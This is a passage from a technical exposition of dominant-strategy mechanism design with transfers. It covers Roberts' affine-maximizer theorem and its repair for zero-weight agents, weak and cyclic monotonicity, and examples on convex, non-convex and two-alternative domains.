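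By complementarity, γ(b, a) = −γ(a, b). By addition, γ(a, c) ≤ γ(a, b) + γ(b, c). Applying the same inequality to the route from a to b through c gives γ(a, b) ≤ γ(a, c) + γ(c, b), which rearranges to the opposite inequality. So the uniform leads add exactly:

γ(a, c) = γ(a, b) + γ(b, c).

Because γ adds in this way, we can write each γ(a, b) as the difference between a number attached to b and a number attached to a. If we fix any alternative r and set k(r) = 0 and k(a) = γ(r, a) for every other a, then γ(a, b) = k(b) − k(a) for every pair.

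Let C(a, b) be the interior of the set obtained by subtracting γ(a, b) from every entry of every lead in P(a, b). C(a, b) contains every positive uniform lead. For any third alternative c, the sum of a lead in C(a, b) and a lead in C(b, c) is still in C(a, c), because γ(a, b) + γ(b, c) = γ(a, c).

The shifted sets are all the same set C. Let α be in C(a, b). For a small enough uniform lead δ, α − δ is also in C(a, b), and δ is in C(b, c), so their sum α is in C(a, c). Exchanging b and c gives the reverse inclusion, so C(a, b) = C(a, c). A similar argument shows that the first alternative in the pair does not matter either. Changing one alternative at a time then gives C(a, b) = C(a, c) = C(b, c) = C(b, a), which requires a third alternative. The set C is closed under addition, and it does not overlap −C, the set of all −α with α in C. If a lead is outside C, every smaller lead is in −C.

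It remains to show that C is exactly one side of a flat boundary. The main step is showing that C is convex. Suppose α is in C but α/2 is not. Then every lead β smaller than α/2 is in −C, and so is 2β, because −C is also closed under addition. But if β is close enough to α/2, then 2β is close enough to α to lie in C, which is impossible because C and −C do not overlap. So C contains half of each of its members and, being closed under addition, the midpoint of any two. Since C contains none of its boundary points, it is therefore convex.

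C does not contain the zero lead, because −C would then contain it too. Since C is convex, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a flat surface through the zero lead with C entirely on one side. That is, there are numbers w_1, …, w_n, not all zero, such that Σ w_i α_i > 0 for every α in C. No w_i can be negative, because raising agent i's entry far enough would then make the sum negative while keeping the lead in C. Dividing the w_i by their total makes them sum to one.

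C also contains every lead with a positive weighted sum. If it left out such a lead α, every smaller lead would be in −C and so have a negative weighted sum. But smaller leads close enough to α have positive weighted sums, a contradiction. So C consists of exactly the leads whose weighted sum is positive.

Now suppose the rule picks a at profile v. For every other alternative b, a's lead over b is in P(a, b), so after the shift it lies in C or on its boundary. Hence

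Σ_i w_i (v_i(a) − v_i(b)) − γ(a, b) ≥ 0.

Replacing γ(a, b) with k(b) − k(a) gives

Σ_i w_i v_i(a) + k(a) ≥ Σ_i w_i v_i(b) + k(b),

so a has the highest score.

### Ranking columns of values

Mishra and Sen prove the theorem another way, which connects it to Arrow's theorem. They first consider neutral rules, which treat all alternatives symmetrically. If everyone's values for the opera house and the park are swapped, a neutral rule swaps how it treats the two. Their key idea is that an implementable neutral rule ranks columns of values, such as (6, 7, 5) for b and (0, 8, 9) for c in the running example.

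To deal with ties, they define a choice set at each profile, which contains every alternative the rule would pick if everyone's value for it rose by any amount, however small. One column ranks above another if, at some profile that contains both, the first column's alternative is in the choice set and the other's is not. If both alternatives are in the choice set, the columns rank equally. Under the greatest-total rule, (6, 7, 5) ranks above (0, 8, 9), because b wins by 18 to 17.

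For an arbitrary rule, such comparisons might contradict one another. Under PAD, the comparison of two columns does not depend on the other columns in the profile, and under neutrality it does not depend on which alternatives the two columns belong to. Any two columns can be compared, because a profile can consist entirely of copies of those two. Mishra and Sen use a profile with three different columns to show that the comparisons never form a cycle, so their argument also needs three alternatives.

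They then show that the ranking has three properties. A column that is higher for every agent ranks higher. Adding the same amount to an agent's entry in two columns does not change their order, even if the amount differs between agents. The ranking is also continuous, so it does not jump as columns change gradually. Blackwell and Girshick had shown in 1954 that any ranking of columns of real numbers with these properties compares them by a weighted sum.

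Part of the reason is that the columns ranking at least as high as a given column z form a convex set. Let x and y be two such columns, and suppose their midpoint m ranked below z. Then x would rank above m. Adding the same amounts to two columns preserves their order, and adding half of y − x turns x into m and m into y, so m would rank above y. This is a contradiction, because y ranks at least as high as z, which ranks above m. Since the set is convex, a flat surface through z gives the weights. The surfaces for different columns must be parallel, again because adding the same amounts to two columns preserves their order.

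Neutral rules add no fixed numbers to the weighted sums, so Mishra and Sen extend the result to rules that aren't neutral by giving each alternative a bonus. They start from the profile where everyone values every alternative at zero. If a is not in the choice set there, they raise everyone's value for a by the same amount until it is, and take that amount as a's bonus. Alternatives already in the choice set get a bonus of zero. When everyone values each alternative at its bonus, all alternatives tie.

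Suppose the planner adds these bonuses to each agent's reported values before applying the original rule. The new rule is neutral. It is also implementable, because the planner can charge each agent what the original rule would have charged on the adjusted reports, minus the bonus of the chosen alternative. So the new rule maximises a weighted sum of values. If the weights are scaled to sum to one, the original rule maximises the same sum minus each alternative's bonus, so k(a) is the negative of a's bonus.

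Mishra and Sen show that if a neutral, implementable rule also ignores which agent sent which report, it must pick the alternative with the greatest total value.

Theorists tried to escape Arrow's theorem by letting the group ranking depend on numerical utilities instead of individual rankings. If the group's order of two alternatives depends only on people's utilities for those two, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone is, then the method amounts to a ranking of columns of utilities. Many such rankings exist, including weighted sums and the ranking by lowest value. To narrow them down, theorists impose conditions on which comparisons between people's utilities should count.

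With transfers, nobody needs to impose these conditions. Adding 5 to all of an agent's values does not change its preferences between alternatives at given prices, so payments cannot distinguish the two types. The order of two columns therefore cannot depend on any agent's overall level of value. This excludes the ranking by lowest value and explains the contradiction in the two-agent example.

Money does, however, fix a scale for each agent. If all of an agent's values double, the agent would pay twice as much to have b instead of a, and a rule may respond to that. If the rule had to ignore such changes of scale too, only one agent could have a positive weight. Transfers make non-dictatorial rules possible because they reveal how strongly, in money, each agent prefers one alternative to another.

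### Agents with zero weight

Roberts stated that, on the unrestricted domain with at least three alternatives, a rule is implementable if and only if it is an affine maximizer. Carbajal and colleagues showed that an affine maximizer may not be implementable when some agents have zero weight. They note that Rozenshtrom had already found the problem and its solution independently, in work from 1999.

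In their example, the rule always picks one of agent 1's favourites, breaking ties by choosing the one agent 2 likes least. This is an affine maximizer with a weight of 1 on agent 1 and 0 on agent 2, because it always maximises agent 1's value. But suppose agent 1 values a and b at 10 and c at 0. The rule then picks b if agent 2 values a at 5 and b at 3, and picks a if agent 2 values a at 3 and b at 5.

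If agent 2 prefers a by 2, they will accept b only if the price for a is at least 2 higher than the price for b. If they prefer b by 2, they will accept a only if the price for b is at least 2 higher than the price for a. No prices satisfy both conditions. A dominant strategy must be best at every profile, including those with exact ties, even though such ties may be rare.

The proof of Roberts' theorem is unaffected, since it shows only that every implementable rule is an affine maximizer. The gap arises when several alternatives tie for the highest score. An agent with zero weight cannot change any score, but it may still influence which tied alternative wins, and the weighted sum does not restrict how.

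The simplest remedy is to break ties in a way that does not depend on the reports, as Ma and colleagues do in their version of the VCG mechanism. Agents with zero weight then have no influence and no reason to lie. But this excludes some implementable rules. For example, the planner could choose agent 2's favourite among the alternatives that agent 1 likes best, or run a VCG mechanism among the remaining agents over those alternatives and charge them accordingly.

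To describe all the implementable rules, Carbajal and colleagues define a lexicographic affine maximizer. Start with an affine maximizer and fix the reports of all the agents with positive weight. What remains is a rule for the agents with zero weight, which chooses among the tied alternatives. The definition places a condition on this smaller rule, depending on how many alternatives it can return:

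- If it can return only one, there is no further condition.
- If it can return exactly two, it must be implementable in its own right.
- If it can return three or more, it must itself be a lexicographic affine maximizer, with new weights and fixed numbers for the remaining agents.

The definition is recursive, but it ends because each round involves fewer agents. The new weights may depend on the reports of the agents with positive weight, including information that has no bearing on those agents' own incentives, such as the overall level of agent 1's values. For instance, agent 2 might break agent 1's ties when agent 1's highest value is above 100, and agent 3 might break them otherwise.

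Under the repaired theorem, a rule on the unrestricted domain that can return at least three alternatives is implementable if and only if it is a lexicographic affine maximizer. The "only if" part follows by applying Roberts' theorem repeatedly. If the whole rule is implementable, so is each smaller rule, because the agents with zero weight must still have no reason to lie once the other reports are fixed. For the "if" part, Carbajal and colleagues construct payments in rounds, using weighted VCG payments for agents with positive weight and then repeating this for the remaining agents. When a smaller rule can return exactly two alternatives, each agent faces a threshold that depends on the others' reports. The agent gets one alternative, and pays the threshold, if its value for that alternative exceeds its value for the other by more than the threshold.

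The neutral version of the theorem needs the same correction. Mishra and Sen also state it as an equivalence, but the rule that breaks agent 1's ties against agent 2 is neutral in their sense, and no payments implement it.

Carbajal and colleagues' introduction lists PAD as a third condition equivalent to the other two, but their example shows that PAD is not sufficient for implementability. If the rule picks a, and every agent's value for a then rises by more than its value for any other alternative, a becomes agent 1's only favourite and the rule still picks it. The rule therefore satisfies PAD, although it is not implementable. PAD is enough to establish that a rule is an affine maximizer, but not that it breaks ties in a way that makes it implementable.

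None of these complications arise if every agent is decisive, meaning that it can make any alternative win, whatever the others report. Lavi and colleagues assume this in a separate proof of a weaker version of Roberts' theorem. The proof builds directly on monotonicity conditions like the one for a single agent. An agent with zero weight cannot be decisive, because its report cannot make an alternative win over one with a higher score. So if every agent is decisive, all the weights are positive, and the implementable rules are exactly the affine maximizers that the generalised Groves payments can implement.

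## The case that the range of possible preferences decides: monotonicity conditions

Roberts' theorem does not cover auctions, because its proof needs every list of values to be possible. A bidder who cares only about the items it receives is indifferent between any two outcomes that give it the same items, and a bidder who can throw items away never values a larger bundle less than a smaller one it contains. When there are two or more bidders, PAD does not restrict the rule at all. It applies only when every agent's value for the chosen alternative rises by more than its value for any other. Some other alternative differs from the chosen one only in what bidder 1 receives, and bidder 2's values for these two always rise by the same amount, so this never happens.

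In *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) therefore take a given rule and the types that agents might have, and ask whether any payments make the rule truthful on that domain, rather than looking for a formula that every implementable rule shares. The domain matters because each additional type adds possible lies that the payments must deter.

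### Comparing two types

Weak monotonicity (W-Mon), which served earlier as a step towards PAD, gives a first test. Hold the others' reports fixed, and suppose the rule picks a when an agent's type is v and b when it is v′. Both types face the same prices, so truthful reporting requires

v′(b) − v′(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

Every implementable rule satisfies this condition on every domain, so a single pair of types can be enough to show that a rule is not implementable. The rule that maximises the lowest value violates it in the two-agent example that introduced Roberts' theorem, because the choice moves from a to b even though agent 1's preference for b over a shrinks from 2 to 1.5.

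The rule fails in the same way when agents divide private goods, where Roberts' theorem does not apply. In the *Supplement to "Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation"*, Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which two agents each receive one of two objects. Agent 2 values the objects at 1 and 2. If agent 1 values them at 4 and 10, it gets the first, because the lowest value is then 2 instead of 1. If agent 1 values them at 0.5 and 2, it gets the second, because the lowest value is then 1 instead of 0.5. Agent 1 therefore gets the second object when it values that object at 1.5 more than the first, but not when it values it at 6 more.

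W-Mon only restricts how the chosen alternative responds when one agent's type changes. The same supplement contains an implementable rule that violates a natural extension of W-Mon to joint changes. Each of two agents either receives a service or does not. The rule serves an agent if its value exceeds 2v − 10, where v is the other agent's value, and charges it that threshold. If both values are 9, the threshold is 8 and the rule serves both agents. If both are 11, the threshold is 12 and the rule serves neither, although both value the service more. Neither agent can gain by misreporting, because its threshold depends only on the other's report.

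### A rule that passes every comparison and still fails

W-Mon is not always sufficient. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a counterexample with one agent, three alternatives and three possible types. The example is easiest to follow if we think of the alternatives as zero, one and two units of a good.

| | Value of zero units | Value of one unit | Value of two units | The rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
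| Type 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | zero units |
| Type 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | one unit |
| Type 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | two units |

Let zero units be free. One unit must cost at least 55, or type 1 would ask for it. Two units must cost at least 25 more than one, or type 2 would ask for two. Two units must therefore cost at least 80, but type 3 values them at only 75 and would rather have nothing, so no payments implement the rule.

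Every pair of types nevertheless passes the test, so the contradiction appears only when all three types are possible. If only types 1 and 3 were possible, for example, any price from 70 to 75 for two units would work.

### Cycles of alternatives

In 1987, Jean-Charles Rochet used R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's work on convex functions to derive the exact condition for payments to exist. Gui, Müller and Vohra restated it using a directed graph, and *Dominant Strategy Implementation with a Convex Product Space of Valuations* (Cuff, Hong and colleagues, 2011) proves the theorem in that form.

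Fix the others' reports and draw a point for each alternative that the agent can bring about. Then draw an arrow from every alternative a to every other alternative b, with length

ℓ(a, b) = inf { v(b) − v(a) : f(v) = b }.

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum if there are finitely many types. The length is the most by which the price of b can exceed the price of a. If the gap were any larger, some type that should get b would take a instead. If the length is negative, b must be cheaper than a by at least the absolute value of the length.

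In the example, the arrows have these lengths:

| | To zero units | To one unit | To two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| From zero units | | 60 | 75 |
| From one unit | −55 | | 35 |
| From two units | −70 | −25 | |

W-Mon requires every round trip between two alternatives to have nonnegative length. Here the round trips have lengths 60 − 55 = 5, 35 − 25 = 10 and 75 − 70 = 5, so the rule satisfies W-Mon. But the trip from zero units to two, then to one, and back to zero has length 75 − 25 − 55 = −5.

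Suitable prices exist exactly when no cycle of arrows, of any size, has a negative total length. This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. It is necessary because, if suitable prices exist, the price rises by at most the arrow's length at each arrow and returns to its starting value at the end of the cycle. The lengths must therefore add up to at least zero.

The proof in the other direction constructs the prices. Choose any alternative as a starting point and make it free. Set the price of every other alternative equal to the length of the shortest route to it from the start. A shortest route exists because there are finitely many alternatives and going round a cycle never shortens a route. The shortest route to b cannot be longer than the shortest route to a followed by the arrow from a to b, so

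π_b ≤ π_a + ℓ(a, b).

Every type that gets b therefore values it above a by at least the difference in price, and has no reason to lie.

Suppose type 3 valued two units at 85 instead of 75. The arrows to two units would then have lengths 85 and 45, and the troublesome cycle would have length 85 − 25 − 55 = 5. The shortest routes from zero units to one and two units have lengths 60 and 85, so prices of 0, 60 and 85 implement the rule. If zero units are free, these are the highest prices that do so. The lowest are 55 for one unit and 80 for two, which are the lengths of the shortest routes back to zero units with their signs reversed.

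The unrestricted domain leaves no such slack. For agent 2 in the running example, with the others' reports fixed, the arrow from a to b has length 0, the arrow from b to c has length 2, and each reverse arrow has the same length with the opposite sign. The shortest routes from a to a, b and c therefore have lengths 0, 0 and 2, which are agent 2's VCG prices for those alternatives.

Cyclic monotonicity can also be stated without arrows. In a group with one person of each type, each holding the alternative the rule gives their type, the total value must not rise if people pass their alternatives around a circle. In the example, the total under the rule is 0 + 60 + 75 = 135. If type 1 took one unit, type 2 took two and type 3 took none, it would rise to 55 + 85 + 0 = 140. If prices made each person's own alternative their favourite, no such gain would be possible, because the prices cancel when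 everyone's net values are added up. W-Mon rules out only gains from swaps between two people.

### When comparing pairs is enough

Checking cycles can be laborious, because each arrow's length is a lower bound over all the types that get some alternative, and the lengths may change whenever another agent's report changes. So it is useful to know on which domains W-Mon alone guarantees that payments exist.

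Monotonicity is enough for transfers to implement a rule when types are one-dimensional and higher types always gain more from moving up to a higher alternative. In an auction of a single painting, the rule only has to ensure that a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser. *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026) applies the same ideas to an insurer that cannot observe its customers' risk. It proves that premiums can implement a set of contracts exactly when the contracts satisfy cyclic monotonicity. If types are suitably ordered, it is enough for the contracts to be submodular, which roughly means that higher types never bear a larger part of an additional loss.

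With multi-dimensional types, the three-type example fails because the domain is so small. Suppose the agent might also be of a fourth type, which values one unit at 54 and two units at 78. Whatever the rule gives this type, it violates W-Mon:

- If it gives zero units, compare type 3. The choice has moved from two units to zero, although the value of two units has risen from 75 to 78.
- If it gives one unit, compare type 1. The choice has moved from zero units to one, although the value of one unit has fallen from 55 to 54.
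- If it gives two units, compare type 2. The choice has moved from one unit to two, although the value of the second unit has fallen from 25 to 24.

The fourth type is a weighted average of the other three, with weights 0.32, 0.46 and 0.22. If we plot each type by its value for one unit and its value for two, the types for which the rule has no possible choice fill a triangle with corners at (50, 75), (55, 75) and (55, 80). This triangle lies entirely inside the one whose corners are the three original types.

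A domain is convex if it contains every weighted average of its types. Any convex domain that includes the three original types also includes the small triangle, so no rule that satisfies W-Mon there can treat the three types as the example does. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved more generally in 2005 that if there are finitely many alternatives and each agent's domain is convex, a deterministic rule is implementable if and only if it satisfies W-Mon.

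A connected domain is not enough for W-Mon to guarantee implementability. Bikhchandani and colleagues take as their domain the three sides of the larger triangle, which surround the small triangle without touching it. Their rule gives zero units on the side from type 1 to type 3, two on the side from type 3 to type 2, and one on the side from type 2 to type 1. This rule satisfies W-Mon, but no payments implement it.

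### Why convexity works

*Supplementary Material for Monotonicity and Implementability*, by Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, contains a short proof of Saks and Yu's theorem. For each alternative a, the proof uses the region of types whose value for a exceeds their value for every other alternative b by at least ℓ(b, a). This region contains every type that gets a, and perhaps a few more on its boundary.

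Suppose some type v belongs to all the regions. W-Mon then implies that ℓ(a, b) is exactly v(b) − v(a) for every pair, so the lengths around any cycle add up to zero and payments exist. If no type belongs to all the regions, some regions do not meet, and a flat surface can separate them, cutting the domain into two convex parts. On each part the rule either returns fewer alternatives or has fewer regions that meet, so repeated cutting eventually leads to parts on which payments exist.

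The last step is to join the parts. Adding a constant to the payments on one part makes the agent's utility agree where the two parts meet. W-Mon ensures that, along the straight line from a type in one part to a type in the other, the rate at which utility changes never falls. If an agent at the far end reported the type at the near end, its utility would change at only the initial rate along the whole line, so it does at least as well by reporting truthfully. The proof uses convexity here because the line has to stay inside the domain.

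Bikhchandani and colleagues had already proved two special cases, the first for what they call rich domains. Everybody may know that the agent likes certain alternatives at least as much as certain others, as when one bundle contains another. A domain is rich if it includes every list of non-negative values consistent with that knowledge. The proof gives explicit prices. It makes one alternative r free, chosen so that the agent might prefer it to any other, such as the largest bundle the agent can win. The price of any other alternative a is the largest amount by which any type that gets r values a above r. Types that get r then have no reason to switch, and by W-Mon no type that gets something else would rather have r.

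Suppose, however, that some type gets a but would rather have b at these prices. Raise its value for r until r is better than a but worse than b, and raise its value for a by a much smaller amount. This new type belongs to the domain because the domain is rich. The rule cannot give it r, since it prefers b, and cannot give it a, since it prefers r. The rule must therefore give it something whose value has not changed, although its value for a has risen, and this violates W-Mon. (If the agent always likes some other alternative at least as much as a, its value for that alternative may have to rise too, but the prices exclude that alternative in the same way.)

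Their other case covers auctions of identical units where each unit's value to the bidder has a ceiling. Leaving aside ties at the edges of the domain, the rule must give k − 1 units to a type that values each of the first k − 1 units at its ceiling and later units at nothing, and k units once that type's value for the kth unit has risen to the ceiling. The value at which the rule switches is the price of the kth unit, and adding up these prices gives the payment for any quantity.

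Later work extends the theorem to types that are not just lists of values. In *Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments*, a type is a point in a convex set, and the value of each alternative can be any continuous function of that point. With finitely many alternatives, a rule is then implementable if and only if it is implementable along every straight line of types. *Convex Choice* (2024) generalises the one-dimensional result by finding conditions on how values vary with a multi-dimensional type that make W-Mon sufficient.

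### Domains that are not convex

In *Monotonicity and Implementability*, Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010) characterised the domains on which W-Mon is sufficient for every randomised rule that uses only finitely many lotteries. A randomised rule picks a lottery over the alternatives, which the agent values at its average value. Adding the same amount to all of an agent's values never changes its preferences, so they treated types that differ only in this way as the same. If the resulting set of types has at least two dimensions, W-Mon is sufficient for every such rule if and only if the set is convex, apart from possibly missing some boundary points.

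The proof generalises the three-type example. If a two-dimensional domain is not convex, it contains three types whose triangle includes a gap outside the domain. Ashlagi and colleagues place a small triangle inside the gap, divide the rest of the plane into three regions around it, and assign a different lottery to each region. The resulting rule satisfies W-Mon, but the three types form a cycle of negative length.

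All types on the border between those that get a and those that get b have the same difference between v(a) and v(b). With three alternatives and no lotteries, the sides of the small triangle can therefore run in only three directions, as in the example. A suitable lottery can tilt a side in any direction, so the triangle can be made to fit whatever types surround the gap.

W-Mon can suffice for deterministic rules even on some domains that are not convex. The best-known example is gross substitutes, which economists use to model bidders who want several items. When some prices rise, such a bidder still wants the items it already wanted whose prices have not changed. A weighted average of two lists of values with this property may not have it, so the domain is not convex. Ashlagi and colleagues cite it as a domain where W-Mon does not suffice for randomised rules. But Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy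 (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, proved that every deterministic rule on this domain that satisfies W-Mon is implementable.

Their general theorem has three main requirements. The domain must have no holes, meaning that any loop of types can shrink to a point without leaving the domain. The region of types belonging to each alternative must be in one piece. If the regions of two alternatives do not touch, a chain of touching regions must connect them, and the price limits along that chain must imply the limit for the pair. The triangle's three sides fail the first requirement because they form a loop around a hole.

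### Lotteries without limit

Even on a convex domain, W-Mon can fail to be sufficient if there are infinitely many outcomes. A randomised rule can have infinitely many because its probabilities can vary continuously with the reports. In an example from the supplement by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a buyer may receive up to two identical units and values the first at v_1 and the second at v_2, each between 0 and 1. The buyer gets at least one unit with probability (v_1 + 2v_2)/3, and gets both with probability v_2/3. If the two values change by d_1 and d_2, the quantity that W-Mon requires to be non-negative is (d_1 + d_2)²/3, so the rule always satisfies W-Mon, but no transfers implement it.

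If payments implemented this rule, an honest buyer's utility would grow with v_1 at a rate equal to the probability of getting the first unit, and with v_2 at a rate equal to the probability of getting the second. As the values rise from (0, 0) to (1, 1), utility would then grow by 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 if we raise v_1 first, but by 1/6 + 5/6 = 1 if we raise v_2 first. The difference in utility between (0, 0) and (1, 1) cannot be both 1/3 and 1, so no payments implement this rule.

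*Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces* (Archer and Kleinberg, 2008) shows that a rule on a convex domain is implementable if and only if it satisfies two conditions near every type. Nearby types must satisfy W-Mon, and the change in utility around every small enough triangle of types with a corner at that type must be zero. The second condition is called vortex-freeness. If the outcome changes smoothly with the report, vortex-freeness becomes a symmetry condition: v_2 must affect the probability of the first unit exactly as much as v_1 affects the probability of the second. In the example, these effects are 2/3 and 0, so the condition fails.

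With finitely many outcomes on a convex domain, W-Mon implies vortex-freeness. The outcome is constant within each region, so inconsistencies in utility can arise only at the borders. W-Mon fixes the price difference between the two outcomes at each border. Where several borders meet, these price differences are all differences between the values of a single type, so they sum to zero.

### Checking only small lies

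Archer and Kleinberg's theorem implies that, on a convex domain, a rule is implementable if it is implementable in a small neighbourhood of every type. A designer can therefore compare a rule's choices at slightly different reports instead of at every pair of reports. Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, proved related results for many settings, including some in which agents report only rankings.

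On other domains, checking only small lies may not be enough. Mishra, Pramanik and Roy (2016), in *Local incentive compatibility with transfers*, found that when values have a single peak along a line of alternatives, a mechanism can deter every small lie without deterring all lies. To deter all lies, it must also assign the same payment to any two reports that lead to the same alternative. For gross substitutes, however, Kumar and Roy (2024), in *Local incentive compatibility on gross substitutes and other non-convex type-spaces*, found that deterring small lies is sufficient.

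### Cycles of length zero

On some convex domains, W-Mon has an even stronger consequence. Cuff and colleagues assume that the agent's value for each alternative can lie anywhere in some interval, whatever its other values are, and that each alternative's region has a nonempty interior. They prove that if a rule satisfies W-Mon, every cycle has length zero.

The argument that a round trip from a to b and back cannot have positive length shows why independent values matter. If the length were positive, there would be a band of types for which the value of a minus the value of b was too small for the rule to pick a and too large for it to pick b. We can move a type from well inside a's region into this band by raising its values for both alternatives, with b rising by more. The rule cannot pick a or b there, and it cannot pick any other alternative because the value of a has risen while the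 values of the others have not changed. So no such band exists.

When all round trips have length zero, the rule determines the agent's payments up to a constant, the uniqueness property discussed earlier. Edelman and Weymark's *The Structure of Dominant Strategy Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* shows that many round trips must have length zero under weaker assumptions, and identifies situations in which all of them must.

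### A test or a formula

Theorists who hope to extend Roberts' theorem to auctions, as Dobzinski and Nisan do, want a formula for the implementable rules. With a formula like the affine maximizer's, a planner can compare all the possible rules by varying the weights and fixed numbers. W-Mon and cyclic monotonicity only test a rule that somebody has already proposed. Archer and Kleinberg acknowledge that designing a rule from these conditions is hard. In 2008 they knew of only one mechanism in the computer science literature, by Lavi and Swamy, that was designed directly from the cycle inequalities.

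The objection is weak for a single agent, because a formula always exists. Edelman and Weymark prove that if a rule for one agent is implementable on any domain, however irregular, it extends to the unrestricted domain and solves an affine maximisation problem. By the taxation principle, the rule picks the alternative with the highest v(a) − π_a, so each fixed number in the formula is the negative of a price. In the three-type example, no such extension exists because no alternative works for types in the small triangle.

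With several agents, the fixed numbers in each agent's problem can depend on everyone else's reports. Chung and Ely (2002) showed that a rule is implementable if and only if there are functions w_i such that, at every profile, the chosen alternative maximises v_i(a) + w_i(a, v_−i) for every agent i at once. This condition applies to every domain, but Bikhchandani and colleagues consider W-Mon more informative, because using Chung and Ely's condition means searching for the functions themselves. Neither approach removes the difficulty of finding functions that lead all the agents to the same alternative.

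The tests can still help with design. Archer and Kleinberg prove a "truthful stitching" theorem: if a designer divides a convex domain into well-behaved pieces and uses a different implementable rule on each, the combined rule is implementable provided W-Mon also holds across the borders. Many algorithms have this form, since they branch on their input and do something simple in each branch.

On the unrestricted domain, W-Mon implies PAD, which in turn leads to Roberts' weighted sums. On smaller domains, W-Mon alone does not imply weighted sums. When Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan derived them for certain combinatorial auctions in 2003, they had to add another condition.

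## How varied preferences must be for Roberts' conclusion to hold

Roberts' proof assumes at least three alternatives and agents whose values can be sufficiently extreme. If either condition fails, payments can implement rules that do not maximise any weighted sum of values. However, the theorem's conclusion still holds on some domains much smaller than the unrestricted one, so which types are missing matters more than how many.

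### Two alternatives

Suppose a town must put a hospital at site x or site y, and let d_i be agent i's value for x minus its value for y. At given prices, the agent's preference between the sites depends only on d_i. By the taxation principle, a rule is therefore implementable if and only if, for any reports by the others, each agent i faces a threshold such that the rule picks x when d_i is above it and y when d_i is below it. Carbajal and colleagues state this test as a proposition. The threshold is the price of x minus the price of y, and it is infinite if the others' reports leave the agent no influence.

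So the planner only has to make sure that a rise in d_i never moves the choice from x to y, and a great many formulas do that. Marchant and Mishra (2014), in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, give the example of two agents and a rule that picks x when

d_1³ + d_2 ≥ 0.

If d_1 = 2 and d_2 = −5, the left side is 3, so the rule picks x, and neither agent gains by lying. Agent 1's threshold is the cube root of 5, about 1.71, so it pays 1.71 for x, which it prefers to y by 2. Agent 2's threshold is −8, so it would have to pay 8 more for y than for x, but it prefers y by only 5.

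No weights reproduce this rule. It is balanced when (d_1, d_2) is (0, 0), (1, −1) or (2, −8), so a weighted sum w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + k would have to equal zero at all three points. That forces k = 0, then w_1 = w_2, and then 2w_1 = 8w_2, so both weights are zero. An affine maximizer trades off the two agents' monetary values at a constant rate, but here the rate depends on the size of agent 1's preference. For example, a preference of 1 outweighs any opposing preference below 1, and a preference of 10 outweighs any below 1,000.

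Marchant and Mishra express the thresholds as a formula. They assume that each agent can bring about either alternative whatever the others report, and that the possible values of d_i form an interval. A rule is then implementable if and only if it picks x when a sum of "generalised utilities" is positive and y when the sum is negative. An agent's generalised utility may depend on all agents' reports, as long as it rises with the agent's own d_i and never falls when another agent's d_j rises. In the cubic rule, the two terms are d_1³ and d_2.

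An arbitrary implementable rule fits this form if agent i's generalised utility is d_i minus the agent's threshold. If the rule picks x, every agent's d_i is at or above its threshold, so the sum cannot be negative. If it picks y, every agent's d_i is at or below its threshold, so the sum cannot be positive. The planner can use the formula to design rules, since payments exist for any functions with the two properties. But it restricts the possible rules far less than the affine formula, which leaves only the weights and one fixed number to choose. It also excludes majority voting, where one voter often cannot change the result.

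Marchant and Mishra recover the weighted sums with a condition they call independence, which the cubic rule breaks. Each pair in the rows below gives the two agents' values for the site.

| Values for x | Values for y | d_1³ + d_2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 5) | 8 − 5 = 3 | x |
| (1, 3) | (0, 5) | 1 − 2 = −1 | y |
| (1, 3) | (1, 2) | 0 + 1 = 1 | x |
| (2, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 − 2 = −1 | y |

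The values (2, 0) support x more strongly than (1, 3) do when compared with (0, 5), but less strongly when compared with (1, 2). Independence forbids such reversals. When every agent's values can lie anywhere in an open interval with no upper limit, an implementable rule that satisfies independence must be an affine maximizer. An implementable rule maximises a weighted sum of values, with no fixed numbers added for the alternatives, if it respects unanimous preferences and its comparisons of columns of values are transitive. This second result also holds when the intervals are bounded.

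With three or more alternatives and an unrestricted domain, Roberts' conclusion does not need an independence assumption. Two columns, each listing every agent's value for one alternative, can appear in the same profile with a third column to compare both against, and incentive compatibility alone makes the comparisons consistent. With only two alternatives, (2, 0) and (1, 3) as columns for x never appear in the same profile.

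### Values with an upper limit

A third alternative is not enough if agents' values are bounded. Mishra and Sen report an example by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu in which two agents value each of a, b and c at some number strictly between 0 and 1. In an equivalent form, the rule is:

- If agent 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b, choose c.
- Otherwise, choose the alternative with the highest score, where the scores are the total value of a minus 1.5, the total value of b and the total value of c.

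If agent 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b, agent 2 has no influence and pays nothing. Otherwise agent 2 faces an ordinary affine maximizer, and the generalised Groves prices work, which are 1.5 − v_1(a) for a, −v_1(b) for b and −v_1(c) for c.

Agent 1's prices for a and b follow the same pattern, 1.5 − v_2(a) and −v_2(b). The price of c exceeds the price of b by

min{v_2(b) − v_2(c), 0.5}.

Under the greatest-total rule, agent 1 would pay the full amount by which agent 2 prefers b to c in order to get c instead of b. Here it pays at most 0.5. If agent 2 prefers b by 0.5 or less, these are the Groves prices. If agent 2 prefers b by more, agent 1 takes c over b exactly when it values c at least 0.5 more, as the rule being implemented requires.

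It remains to check that agent 1 never prefers a when the rule selects c. The score of a is below 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 because each agent values a at less than 1, and at these prices agent 1's utility from a equals that score. If agent 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b, it must value c above 0.5, and its utility from c is then also above 0.5. So the payments implement the rule.

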